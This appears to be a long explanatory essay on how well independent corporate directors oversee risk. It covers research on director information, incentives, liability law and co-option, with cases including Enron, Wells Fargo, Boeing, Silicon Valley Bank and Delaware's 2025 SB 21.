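The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. The average board had ten members, so a 10% increase means changing about one seat, which seems unlikely to change a company's value by that much. The draft's equation also includes the cost of information only in combination with the change in the board. If companies that were hard to understand did badly after 2000 for other reasons, such as the collapse of technology shares, some of their poor performance could look like harm done by outside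 directors.

Companies seem to have known about the problem. In 1996, the share of independent directors was on average 6.9 percentage points lower at companies that were hard to learn about than at other companies. By 2005 the gap had shrunk to 2.0 points, which the researchers attribute partly to pressure to comply with the new rules.

These measures describe how well analysts can predict earnings, which can differ from how well outsiders can judge the risks a board oversees. For example, an oil company's profits might be easy to forecast even if the state of its pipelines is almost impossible for an outsider to judge.

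In *When Do Independent Directors Improve Firms' Information Environments?*, Armstrong, Core and Guay (2012) argue that companies can change how easy they are to understand. They studied 1,892 companies, about 30% of which lacked the independent majority that the exchanges began to require in 2003. Most of the affected boards complied by replacing insiders. The researchers looked at bid-ask spreads, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share. Dealers widen the gap when they fear trading with someone who knows more than they do.

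In this preliminary draft, the part of the spread that reflects this fear generally shrank at companies that had to add independent directors. Their managers also published more frequent and more precise earnings forecasts. The new directors may have demanded better information, or managers may have provided it to attract them.

In one exception, managers who were likely to be entrenched, judging by how many shares insiders owned and how many independent directors had joined under the current chief executive, issued fewer and less precise forecasts after the board became more independent. Adams and Ferreira's model would predict this for an executive who resents being monitored. But entrenchment made no significant difference to the other measures. These measures also capture what investors can see, and directors might be learning more or less than that in private.

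### What directors' trades and meetings reveal

The investor Warren Buffett has often argued that executives keep independent directors uninformed. Ravina and Sapienza tested this in *What Do Independent Directors Know?* by comparing how well executives and independent directors did when they traded their own company's shares. Someone who knows that good news is coming can buy before the price rises. They analyzed 527,999 trades at 10,654 American companies between 1986 and 2003, including 305,349 by executives and 196,211 by independent directors.

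Executives and independent directors both beat the market when they bought shares in their own companies, and the difference between them was fairly small at most time horizons. At the longest horizon, independent directors on the audit committee earned 1.89 percentage points more than other independent directors at the same company. So independent directors do know something about their companies, and those with a specific monitoring job seem to know more.

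The gap was wider at companies with the weakest governance, measured by an index of rules that protect managers from shareholders. Executives at these companies beat the market by 21%, and independent directors earned less. The gap disappeared at the best-governed companies, and Ravina and Sapienza think this is because directors there are better informed. But executives there didn't detectably beat the market either, so perhaps neither group had much private information to trade on.

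Sales are harder to interpret because people sell shares for many reasons, such as diversifying their savings. Neither group generally beat the market when selling, but both did when they sold before a large fall in the share price or around a correction to the company's accounts. Some independent directors apparently knew that trouble was coming, but their trades can't show whether they tried to prevent it.

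The method also covers only directors who trade, and only about half of the independent directors at a typical company did so in a given year. It detects only knowledge that investors would soon care about, so in most years a director who had never heard of a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal accident would trade as profitably as one who had.

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, analyzed the minutes of board meetings at 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. About 67% of the issues discussed concerned supervising management. The directors had only one option to consider on 99% of the issues, and they disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time. They asked for more information or an update on 8% of the issues and took the initiative on 8.1%.

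The 99% figure matters most for risk oversight, because a board that sees a single proposal can accept, reject or question it but doesn't know which alternatives the managers considered and dropped. The low rate of disagreement is harder to interpret, since the directors may have been passive or the chief executives may have dropped proposals they expected the board to reject. The boards weren't entirely passive. In 63% of meetings, they at least once asked for information, took an initiative or did not vote with the chief executive. The sample is also small and unusual, with eleven partly state-owned companies in one country.

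### Two boards that failed differently

In September 2016 Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, agreed to pay $185 million to settle claims that its employees had opened accounts without customers' permission. Managers had set sales targets that many employees could not meet honestly. The bank's independent directors commissioned an investigation and published its report in April 2017.

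According to the report, managers did not list sales practices among the notable risks they reported to the board's risk committee until early 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* had written about the pressure on employees. In May 2015 they told the committee that the bank had fired 230 people. The directors said they did not learn until the 2016 settlement that it had fired about 5,300 for such violations over roughly five years. They had received a true number that gave a very misleading picture. (OpenAI's directors made a broader complaint when they dismissed their chief executive in 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them.)

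The directors could be blamed for the failure they were describing, so they had a reason to emphasize what managers had hidden. They could have asked for the total number of firings, and newspapers had already reported that there was a problem. They acknowledged in the report that the board should have acted sooner to centralize the bank's risk staff. Still, if the report's account of the figures is right, even a more forceful board would have needed better information to see how large the problem was.

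Enron's directors also said that managers and the auditor had misled them. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations largely rejected this defense in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). The auditor, Arthur Andersen, had told the audit committee in early 1999 that some of the company's accounting was high-risk. Later that year the board waived the company's conflict-of-interest rules so that the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, could run private investment funds that did business with Enron. In October 2000 directors saw a presentation showing that about $27 billion of the company's $60 billion in assets were held by affiliates that were not on its balance sheet.

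Enron's managers concealed some important facts, including how much Fastow was earning from the funds. But when the chairman of the compensation committee asked about Fastow's outside income and got no answer, he let the matter drop. The subcommittee concluded that the board had knowingly allowed the high-risk accounting. These directors had enough information to be alarmed, and most of them were independent under the rules of the time. They lacked a reason to act on what they knew, or the willingness to annoy a management team that seemed very successful.

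### Whether industry expertise closes the gap

Expertise helps a director understand what she reads and notice what is missing. Someone who had run a network of bank branches might have asked Wells Fargo's managers how many people they fired each year for faking sales. Some evidence suggests that expertise matters, at least in banking. In *Does Financial Experience Help Banks during Credit Crises?*, Fernandes and Fich (2009) found fewer failures among banks whose outside directors had more financial experience.

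But knowing an industry is different from knowing a company. Harris and Raviv give the example of a finance professor who understands investment decisions better than the executives do but still has to study the company's options before that knowledge is useful. Even an expert who asks the right question needs an honest answer. An accounting professor chaired Enron's audit committee, so a lack of technical knowledge can't have been the whole problem there.

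Directors who know the industry well may also be less independent. They have usually spent their careers in it, so they may have worked with the executives, hope to sell them something, or share the industry's view of which risks are normal. American antitrust law generally bars a person from serving on the boards of two large competitors, which rules out many of the best-informed people. That leaves retired executives, suppliers, customers and academics, and the first three groups are the most likely to have ties to the company.

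The sudden-death studies suggest that investors value an independent director less the longer she has served, perhaps because she grows closer to the managers faster than she learns about the company. But in Adams and Ferreira's model, executives may tell more to a director they regard as a friend, so her ties would make her both better informed and less likely to object.

A board can depend less on executives for information by hiring its own experts, who report to the directors and can examine the company's records. Audit committees already do this when they choose the outside auditor, but the experts have to be independent too. Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from Enron and approved accounting it had told the directors was high-risk.

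## Reputation, liability and careers as motives for directors without equity

A director who learns of a danger still needs a reason to raise it, and Enron's directors may have lacked one. Owning shares gives a director a reason to object to anything that would lower the share price, which is one argument for having mutual fund directors own shares in the funds they oversee. A director without equity needs another motive, such as protecting her reputation and her chances of further board seats, fear of a lawsuit, or a belief that objecting is her job.

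### The theory that reputation is enough

Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that a company can work well even when the people who control it own little of it. Most investors spread their savings over many companies, so they have little reason to watch any one closely. Managers can't spread their careers in the same way. What a manager can earn elsewhere depends partly on how well his present company does, so managers have a reason to watch each other. But the top managers could stop competing and agree to enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense. Fama suggested that outside directors make this less likely. He described them as "professional referees" and thought the market for directors would discipline them by valuing them according to how well they refereed.

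Fama and Jensen (1983) argued that outside directors have a reputational reason to do the job well. Most are managers or senior decision-makers in other large organizations, and most of their earnings depend on their work there. A board seat lets them show other employers that they judge decisions well and can work in a system where the people who propose a decision don't also approve it. Fama and Jensen thought this signal was credible because companies paid outside directors little, while a director's reputation would suffer badly if oversight broke down and an outsider had to take over the company.

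On this account, a director might monitor carefully without owning shares. But the theory fits today's directors less well than those of 1983. Many new directors have already retired, so they have less of a career to protect, and directors' pay is no longer small. The theory also relies on the threat of a takeover, which many organizations don't face. Fama and Jensen recognized that nonprofits lack this threat, and they did not expect a director's professional reputation to be enough there. They wrote that a nonprofit board of insiders and outside experts chosen by insiders would give donors little assurance, and that nonprofits instead generally fill their boards with substantial donors who serve without pay.

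### What happens to directors after a scandal

If the theory is right, directors who fail as monitors should lose seats. Srinivasan (2005), in *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, tested this on 409 companies that corrected their published earnings between 1997 and 2001. The study covered more than 2,000 outside directors, according to Chicago Booth's *The Ramifications of Restatements*. Over the next three years, 48% of directors left the companies that had overstated their earnings, compared with 33% at companies with similar performance. Turnover was 18% at companies whose corrections were technical.

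Directors often leave struggling companies anyway, so the 15-point gap is a better measure of the penalty than the 48%. Directors of the companies that had overstated earnings also left 25% of their seats on other boards, and the share was higher for audit committee members and after more serious errors. Some may have resigned because correcting the accounts left them too little time for other boards. But the higher rates for audit committee members and after more serious errors are consistent with other companies blaming the directors.

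Fich and Shivdasani, in *Financial fraud, director reputation, and shareholder wealth*, found that when a company faced a lawsuit alleging financial fraud, its outside directors left its board no more often than usual but held significantly fewer seats at other companies afterwards. These directors were more likely to lose seats at companies with stronger governance, and those companies' values rose when the directors left.

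Other scandals did less damage to directors. In 2006 and 2007, investigators found that many companies had secretly backdated executives' stock options to days when the share price was lower, which made the options more valuable. Ertimur and Maber found that members of these companies' pay committees lost votes and seats there, but directors suffered no similar penalty at their other companies. They question whether such penalties are large enough to change what directors do beforehand. Researchers at the University of Portsmouth and two other universities analyzed 8,926 American companies between 2004 and 2018. They found that companies rarely dismissed "problem directors" for misconduct and tended to cover up the incidents to protect their own reputations.

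Yermack (2004), in *Remuneration, Retention, and Reputation Incentives for Outside Directors*, estimated how company performance affects the wealth of outside directors at Fortune 500 companies through their pay, their chance of keeping the seat and their chance of gaining others. Together, these made a director about 11 cents richer for every $1,000 added to the company's value. A typical swing in performance changed a director's wealth by about $285,000.

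At that rate, the failure of a $10 billion company would cost a director about $1.1 million, close to what the director in the earlier launch example stood to lose. But Yermack's figure includes pay in shares and options, and a 2002 draft of his paper links the large variation in directors' pay to the changing value of that equity. A director without equity would have at stake only the value of this seat and of other seats she might win.

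Masulis and Mobbs (2017) found that independent directors' reputation incentives vary between companies and over time, and that these differences significantly influence important board decisions. So reputation motivates directors, but a company can't assume that its own board seat is the one they care about most.

### Whether companies reward directors who object

A reputation for objecting helps a director only if the people who fill board seats want someone who objects. Where the chief executive has a strong say over nominations, a director who hopes for more seats has a reason to seem agreeable. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach discuss this trade-off in their survey. The pressure to seem agreeable affects well-run companies too, because a director's next seat may be at a badly run one.

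China offers an unusual chance to see which kind of reputation helps a director's career, because researchers can observe how individual independent directors vote. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao studied votes from 2004 to 2012. They compared directors voting on the same proposal at the same company, so the quality of the company or the proposal can't explain the differences. Directors with more at stake in their careers, judged by their age and the value of their reputations, were more likely to dissent. Dissenters went on to gain more seats on other boards and ran a lower risk of punishment by regulators.

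Du, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, reached a different conclusion from similar data. When an independent director publicly objected to a major decision, the company's share price fell, but the share prices of other companies where the same director sat rose. Investors evidently like having such a person on the board. In the long run, however, the objectors were not rewarded with more board seats, and Du and colleagues point out that controlling shareholders often decide who joins a Chinese board.

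The two papers disagree about whether dissent helps a director's career, and neither settles the question for the United States, where companies generally don't publish how their directors vote. They must report when a director resigns over a disagreement, but if a director objects and stays on, outsiders learn of it mainly by word of mouth.

### An invented director weighs an objection

Suppose a director with no equity believes that a planned product has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Her seat is worth $1.5 million to her, about four and a half years of average pay. If she objects, she has a 20% chance of losing it, so the expected cost of objecting is $300,000. If she says nothing and the disaster happens, there is a 50% chance that people will blame her, which would cost her $2 million. The expected cost of silence is therefore $10,000.

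Objecting therefore costs her thirty times as much as silence. Changing one number at a time shows how far she is from having a financial reason to speak:

| | In the example | Where objecting starts to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 1% | 30% |
| Her loss if blamed | $2 million | $60 million |
| Chance that objecting costs her the seat | 20% | About 0.7% |

Raising the chance of blame wouldn't be enough, since the expected cost of silence would be only $20,000 even if she were certain to be blamed. The $2 million loss is also probably too high. If she held two other seats worth $1.5 million each, losing a quarter of their value, as in Srinivasan's data, would cost her $750,000. A 15-point higher chance of losing this seat would cost another $225,000. The total is under $1 million, and it counts some seats she would have given up anyway.

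The easiest number to change is the value of the seat. If the seat were worth nothing to her, she would lose nothing by objecting, and even $10,000 of expected blame would be a reason to object. This is an argument for unpaid trustees, although an unpaid seat can still carry prestige that its holder wants to keep. But $10,000 is also the most she would spend on finding out about the danger, which is about 33 hours of reading if her time is worth $300 an hour. A trustee with only this motive would readily object to dangers she happened to hear about but wouldn't look very hard for others.

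Punishing negligent directors could discourage other directors from staying silent, and there is some evidence that it does. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, an analysis of Chinese directors' votes, found that independent directors were more likely to vote against management after regulators penalized someone in their board network for negligence. The effect lasted a long time and was stronger when the director shared personal characteristics with the person penalized.

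### Lawsuits, and who pays for them

American shareholders can sue directors, but several protections limit the risk to directors' own money. Under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess a decision that informed, disinterested directors made in good faith. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court nevertheless held the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, liable for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting. The legislature responded the next year by allowing exculpation clauses in company charters, which free directors from paying damages for careless but loyal decisions. These clauses don't cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal gain. Companies also reimburse directors for most legal costs and buy insurance for them.

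In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Black, Cheffins and Klausner found thirteen cases in the 25 years to 2005 in which outside directors of public companies paid damages or legal fees from their own pockets. These cases included the settlements that alarmed directors most, in which ten former Enron directors paid $13 million and WorldCom's directors paid about $25 million.

Black and colleagues concluded that well-insured directors face a real risk only when the company is insolvent, the damages exceed the insurance, the claim under the securities laws is unusually strong, and the people most to blame or other defendants are rich enough to be worth pursuing. Otherwise, the main threats to a director who does her job badly are lost time, aggravation and harm to her reputation. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors*, a condensed version for finance readers, reports very low risk in other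 countries too, despite large differences in their laws.

They also suggest that this may be sensible policy, because directors who risked ruin over every bad outcome might refuse to serve or might reject any project that could fail. But the policy means that liability motivates most outside directors by threatening their reputations.

### The duty of oversight from Caremark to Boeing

Exculpation doesn't protect a director who knowingly ignores her job, and Delaware's courts have built a duty of oversight on that exception. The duty began with a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. Only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would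 make them liable, and he thought shareholders would find such a claim extremely hard to win. He approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty of oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. In both cases they must have known that they were not doing their job. That makes the breach one of loyalty, so the company's charter can't shield them from damages. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though that system had failed.

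Shareholders' chances in oversight suits improved in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, no process that required managers to report on it and no regular discussion of it. Blue Bell's managers dealt with food-safety regulators, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors themselves had to make an effort to oversee a risk so central to the business. The court revived the suit, which the parties later settled for $60 million.

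The Boeing case applied the same reasoning to a much larger company. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and in 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss shareholders' claims against the directors. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, didn't discuss it regularly, had no way of making sure that employees' safety complaints reached it, and treated the first crash largely as a public-relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which was paid by insurers and not by the directors, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety.

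These rulings give directors a good reason to set up a safety committee, put safety on the agenda and keep minutes, but less reason to decide well. A board that receives an honest report of a 1% chance of disaster, discusses it and approves the launch has met the legal test. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit over Citigroup's mortgage losses, distinguishing a failure to notice lawbreaking from a failure to recognize a business risk. If a dangerous product is legal, the duty of oversight may require little more than a way for the board to hear about the danger.

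Few of these claims reach a judgment. In July 2025 a trial began over whether Meta's directors had let the company violate a privacy agreement with federal regulators. The parties settled on the second day of the trial.

### The suit against Silicon Valley Bank's directors

When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes it over and can also sue its directors. Federal law allows these suits for gross negligence even if state law would protect the directors. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, after rising interest rates caused large losses on its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The FDIC sued its former leaders in January 2025.

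In October 2025 Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the FDIC's lawsuit over the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). She ruled that the FDIC had sufficiently alleged that the chief executive, the chief financial officer and more than a dozen other former executives and board members had mismanaged interest-rate and other risks (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure*, 2025). In late August 2026 Stempel reported for Reuters, in *La FDIC obtient gain de cause face à une demande*, that the suit was continuing against 17 people and that the FDIC was seeking billions of dollars for alleged gross negligence and breach of duty. Investors are suing separately, and in June 2025 Judge Wise refused to dismiss any defendant from their case.

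A related case shows how much more protection directors have than executives. The bank's former parent company sued the FDIC for $1.71 billion, and the FDIC answered that the parent was to blame for the risks that caused the bank to fail. In February 2026 Judge Beth Labson Freeman held that the court could judge the former officers by ordinary negligence. California's business judgment rule protects directors, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026). After a 12-day trial, Freeman found that the officers had negligently taken excessive risks with the board's encouragement, and she rejected the $1.71 billion claim. The loss falls on the trust that took over the parent's claims, and the directors were not on trial.

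If the FDIC wins its own suit, the directors may have to pay something themselves. Even so, 17 people can't repay billions of dollars.

### Prevented disasters and very large ones

Reputation and liability both depend on someone seeing a failure and blaming the right person. If a director's objection stops a dangerous launch, nobody learns whether the product would have caused a disaster, but her colleagues see the delay and lost profit. If the risk of disaster was 1%, the launch would probably have gone well, and her objection will look foolish if a competitor sells something similar without trouble.

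A director who approves ten such launches has about a 90% chance of never seeing a disaster, and will probably retire with an excellent reputation. Other companies can learn something about directors from accounting errors, because hundreds of companies restate their earnings within a few years, but disasters are too rare to show much about who is good at preventing them.

The penalties also stop growing long before the harm does, because a director can lose only her seats, her reputation and, in the worst case, her savings. In the launch example, a 1% risk of disaster means $1 billion of expected harm to strangers, while the director's expected cost of staying silent is $10,000. A disaster ten times as bad would not raise her cost.

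Lawsuits over the duty of oversight don't close this gap, because shareholders bring them on the company's behalf to recover the company's losses. The deaths in the Boeing crashes affected the damages only to the extent that they cost Boeing money. Victims can sue the company, but a company that does $100 billion of harm will be bankrupt, and its insurers will pay no more than their policy limits.

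A limited penalty could be enough to make directors object if objecting carried very little risk for them. Protecting them from losing their seats may therefore do more than threatening them with larger damages that they could never pay.

### Duty and professional norms

Many directors would say they object out of duty, and some evidence supports them. The Chinese directors whom Du and colleagues studied objected in public even though it brought them no additional board seats. Some of them may have been planning to leave anyway, in which case they had little to lose by objecting. Serving without pay can also show commitment. Fama and Jensen argued that a nonprofit's board members show other donors that they take the job seriously by continuing to give the nonprofit their own money or time.

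But duty doesn't seem to be directors' only motive, since how often they dissent is related to their age and the value of their reputations, and a colleague's punishment can change their votes. Perhaps the punishment reminded directors of their duty, in which case fear and conscience are hard to separate.

Directors also lack the institutions that support duty in other professions. Doctors and auditors must pass exams, follow a written code and answer to a body that can revoke their licenses. The United States does not license company directors, and the strongest norm on many boards is to be a good colleague. That norm may help explain why Enron's directors did not press Fastow about his outside income.

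A conscientious director also has to decide whom she owes a duty to, because a director who serves only the shareholders will still vote for the launch in the earlier example. Anthropic's trustees rely heavily on a sense of duty to people outside the company.

A company that wants to rely on directors' sense of duty can choose people who have spoken up when doing so hurt their own interests. This may work better than trying to motivate directors through pay or the threat of lawsuits, but the existing directors and the chief executive usually have the most influence over who joins the board, and they may prefer someone easier to work with.

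## Who appoints independent directors and who can remove them

On paper, the independent directors of an American company can stop its chief executive. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts a company's business under the direction of its board, which acts by majority vote. When all members of a ten-person board are present, six votes are enough to dismiss the chief executive or block a launch.

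That power is formal, and it becomes real only if the directors' decision survives opposition. The six directors need a capable successor, and they need shareholders and staff who won't force them to reverse the decision. In 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman but were forced to bring him back within days. Directors must also be willing to vote against someone who may have helped put them on the board.

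### How success buys a friendlier board

*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models a chief executive bargaining with his directors over the board's independence. In the model, his bargaining power depends on how much better he seems than his potential replacements.

Suppose the directors could hire a successor who would reliably earn the company $100 million. The current chief executive is equally likely to earn it $40 million more or $40 million less than their best estimate. An independent board would find out which and replace him if he would earn less than the successor, but a friendly board would not check.

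| | After ordinary results | After excellent results |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' best estimate of his value | $100 million | $130 million |
| Expected value with an independent board | $120 million | $135 million |
| Expected value with a friendly board | $100 million | $130 million |
| Expected value if he leaves | $100 million | $100 million |

After ordinary results, the CEO can't get a friendlier board by threatening to quit, because the company would do just as well with his successor. After excellent results, the directors give in, because they lose only $5 million by giving him the board he wants but $35 million by letting him go.

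By this logic, relaxing the checks on someone who has proved himself costs shareholders little. But good results can come from skill or from risks that haven't gone wrong yet, and directors who can't tell which will relax the checks in both cases. A board could therefore be weakest after a dangerous strategy has produced good results for years. The $5 million also doesn't include any harm to people outside the company.

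### Directors appointed under the current chief executive

Chief executives used to take part openly in choosing directors. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, found that companies appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or when there was no such committee. Share prices also reacted less favorably to independent director appointments at these companies than at others, so investors seem to have placed less value on directors whom the chief executive had helped to pick.

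After Enron, the stock exchanges greatly reduced chief executives' direct role in nominating directors, but chief executives still have influence. Kim, Fahlenbrach and Low cite a 2016 survey by the accounting firm PwC in which almost 90% of directors said their boards found candidates through their own networks, about 52% said they used recommendations from management, and only 18% said they used recommendations from investors.

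*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) proposes measuring this influence by co-option, the share of the board that joined after the current chief executive took office. Suppose a new chief executive inherits a board of ten with seven independent directors, and over six years four of the seven retire and are replaced by four new independent directors. The board is still 70% independent, but only three of its independent directors joined before the chief executive took office.

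In their data on S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010, an average of 69% of directors were independent and 47% had joined under the current chief executive. Only about a third of the average board were independent directors who had joined before the chief executive took office.

Coles and colleagues then compared companies at different levels of co-option. When co-option was one standard deviation higher, or 32 percentage points:

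- The link between poor share returns and the chief executive's dismissal was almost two-thirds weaker. On a fully co-opted board it nearly disappeared.
- The chief executive's pay was 7% higher, or about $345,000 a year, and it was no more closely tied to performance.
- Spending on plant and equipment was 3% higher.

The share of independent directors explained little once the researchers accounted for co-option. Independent directors who joined under the current chief executive were associated with the same weak monitoring as co-opted directors in general. Those who joined earlier were associated with stronger monitoring on every measure, including more dismissals of chief executives for poor performance and lower chief executive pay. This may be one reason so many studies that only count independent directors find no effect.

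The dismissal result depends on a rough measure. Companies seldom admit to firing a chief executive, so Coles and colleagues counted any who left before the age of 60 as dismissed, which must include some who left by choice. Co-option also rises the longer a chief executive stays, and good ones may stay longer. The results held after they removed the part of co-option that time in office could explain.

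The 2002 rules that forced some companies to find an independent majority allowed a stronger test. Every independent director added to satisfy those rules joined under the sitting chief executive, so the reform made boards both more independent and more co-opted. Co-option still raised the chief executive's pay and weakened the link between performance and dismissal, though the evidence on dismissal was weaker than in the earlier analysis. The effect on investment was no longer statistically significant.

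Jiraporn and Lee found that share prices became steadier after companies added independent directors under the same reform. The sitting chief executive had at least accepted those directors, so the finding can't show what directors chosen without him would have done.

Co-option may also weaken threats from outside the company. Miah (2025) finds that co-opted boards shield managers with more takeover defenses and arrange higher pay for managers whose companies then perform poorly.

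### Friends and former colleagues

A director can pass the conventional test of independence, which looks for financial and family ties to the chief executive, and still be close to him. In *It pays to have friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) found that 87% of boards were independent by this test, but only 62% were when they also required enough directors to lack social ties to the chief executive.

Companies whose boards passed both tests paid their chief executives less, tied pay more closely to performance and were quicker to replace a chief executive who did badly. Hwang and Kim also found that chief executives received larger bonuses when the audit committee, which has the best record on misconduct, was formally independent but socially linked to them. However, the researchers inferred social ties from shared backgrounds, such as a university or home region, so the 62% figure is not a count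 of boards without friendships.

But people also hire those they know for good reasons. In *Director Appointments*, Cai, Nguyen and Walkling studied 9,923 appointments between 2003 and 2014 and found that 69% of new directors had professional ties to the existing board, although such people made up only 13% of the possible candidates. Complex companies, where a newcomer would take longest to learn the business, were more likely to appoint someone connected. Investors in these companies reacted better to connected directors and gave them more votes. The researchers think the connections help directors trust each other and work together.

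But when the new director's tie was to the chief executive, share prices reacted worse and shareholders gave fewer votes. So it seems to matter whom a director knows. A director who has worked with other board members may get the benefit of trust without owing anything to the person she monitors. (Cai and colleagues found that educational and social ties had little effect, which is hard to square with Hwang and Kim's results, though the two studies measured different outcomes.)

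*The bright side of co‐opted boards* defends co-opted directors in a similar way. It links them with more innovation, arguing that a chief executive who won't lose his job over one failed project will try more new ideas. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, describes two opposing camps that partly disagree about how to interpret the same fact. When a chief executive's pay depends less on performance, one camp thinks the board is being lenient and the other thinks it is encouraging him to experiment.

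Both could be right about different companies. But a board that reliably protects a chief executive from the consequences of failed experiments is reassuring for risk oversight only if the failures are small and the company bears them.

### When one shareholder controls the vote

At some companies, the person directors need to restrain is a shareholder. Under Delaware law, the holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove any director, with or without a reason. If a founder holds 51% of the votes, he can elect the independent directors, decline to re-elect them, and in most cases dismiss them the day after they oppose him. (Votes and ownership can differ, because companies may issue shares with extra votes. Founders' votes matter at Anthropic as well.)

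Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, argue that independent directors are much less able to protect other shareholders when their election and continued service depend on a controlling shareholder. Even a director who doesn't set out to please the controlling shareholder has little to gain by opposing him.

They propose a new type of director, which they call an enhanced-independence director. Public investors, meaning all shareholders except the controlling one, would decide or at least strongly influence who gets these seats and who keeps them. Lawmakers could give these investors only a veto over the controlling shareholder's candidates, let them elect the directors on their own, or choose something in between. The controlling shareholder could still appoint the rest of the board and run the business.

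Delaware law already allows a company's charter to give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. Companies don't have to adopt this arrangement, though, and a founder with a majority of the votes has little reason to choose it.

Appointment rules alone may not be enough. In *How to Enhance Directors' Independence at Controlled Companies*, Strampelli adds that independent directors need full access to information about deals with the controlling shareholder. He also wants companies to publish more of these directors' views, so that directors who seem too compliant risk their reputations. The remedy also makes directors answer to investors, who may accept a risk that falls on other people.

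### Delaware's 2025 law

Delaware has made it harder to challenge a director's independence in court. Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), enacted in March 2025, governs how courts treat deals between a company and its insiders. Courts must now presume that a director who is independent under exchange rules is also disinterested, unless a shareholder presents "substantial and particularized facts" that show a material interest or relationship.

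Under another clause, a director's nomination or election by a person with a stake in the deal is not by itself evidence that she isn't disinterested. Under a third, most deals with a controlling shareholder are safe from damages claims if a committee of at least two disinterested directors, with power to reject the deal, approves it properly. So directors elected by a controlling shareholder, whose position Bebchuk and Hamdani consider weakest, can now help protect that shareholder from damages claims.

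The courts have upheld SB 21 and read it broadly. Thomas Drew Rutledge, a Clearway Energy shareholder, challenged the company's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling shareholder and argued that SB 21 was unconstitutional, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 survives Delaware Supreme Court confirms validity of DGCL amendments*. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21* (2026) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court rejected his argument in February 2026, holding that the law neither stripped the Court of Chancery of its powers nor unlawfully wiped out existing claims.

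In June 2026 Vice Chancellor Lori Will became the first judge to apply the presumption, in *Ayers v. Foley*. A shareholder had sued over a $50 million grant of shares to the founder and chairman of Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer, and over the directors' own pay. Simmerman, Sorrels and Cramer (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144 and Applies Heightened Presumption*, explain that Will applied the presumption to lawsuits beyond the deals that SB 21 specifically protects. She held that overlapping board seats, shared investments (including minority stakes in professional sports teams) and other business ties with the founder were not enough to overcome it. But she did not dismiss the whole suit, because directors who award themselves pay still face the court's strictest review (Sidley, *Heightened Means Heightened*).

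Coles and colleagues found that directors appointed under a chief executive monitor him less on average. The research on co-option doesn't show that the legislature was wrong, because a judge has to decide whether one director was biased about one deal. But a legal finding that a director is independent is now even weaker evidence of whom she would be willing to oppose.

### Five questions about an overseer's power

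The evidence on appointments, dismissals and pay suggests asking five questions about any overseer, whether a director, a committee or a trustee:

1. **Who appoints the overseer?** Independent directors who joined under the chief executive do not seem to monitor him any better than other co-opted directors.
2. **Who can remove the overseer, and does that person need a reason?** A director whom the founder can dismiss tomorrow may use her vote only once.
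3. **Who sets the overseer's pay?** Delaware boards normally set their own, which frees directors from the chief executive's control over their pay but gives them a reason to stay on good terms with each other.
4. **Who can rewrite the rules?** A veto is worth little if the people it restrains can amend the document that grants it.
5. **Who can leave and take the business along?** An executive whom staff and customers would follow can often undo a decision without having a single vote.

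The last question can apply even to a government. Companies had no vote in Delaware's legislature, but Potter Anderson, the law firm that represented Delaware in the Rutledge case, writes that the state passed SB 21 amid concerns that companies would move elsewhere. The firm also writes that officials wanted to protect the fees those companies pay.

Applied to three kinds of director, the questions give these answers:

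| | Director at a company with no controlling shareholder | Director at a controlled company | Enhanced-independence director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The board's nominating committee, often with the chief executive's influence | The controlling shareholder | Public investors, alone or with a veto |
| Who removes? | A majority of shareholders' votes, which is hard to assemble | The controlling shareholder | Public investors, or nobody without their consent |
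| Who pays? | The board | The board | The board |
| Who can rewrite the rules? | The board and shareholders together | The controlling shareholder and the board he elected | The same people, unless the charter requires public investors' consent |
| Who can leave with the business? | The chief executive, if staff would follow him | Often the founder | Often the founder |

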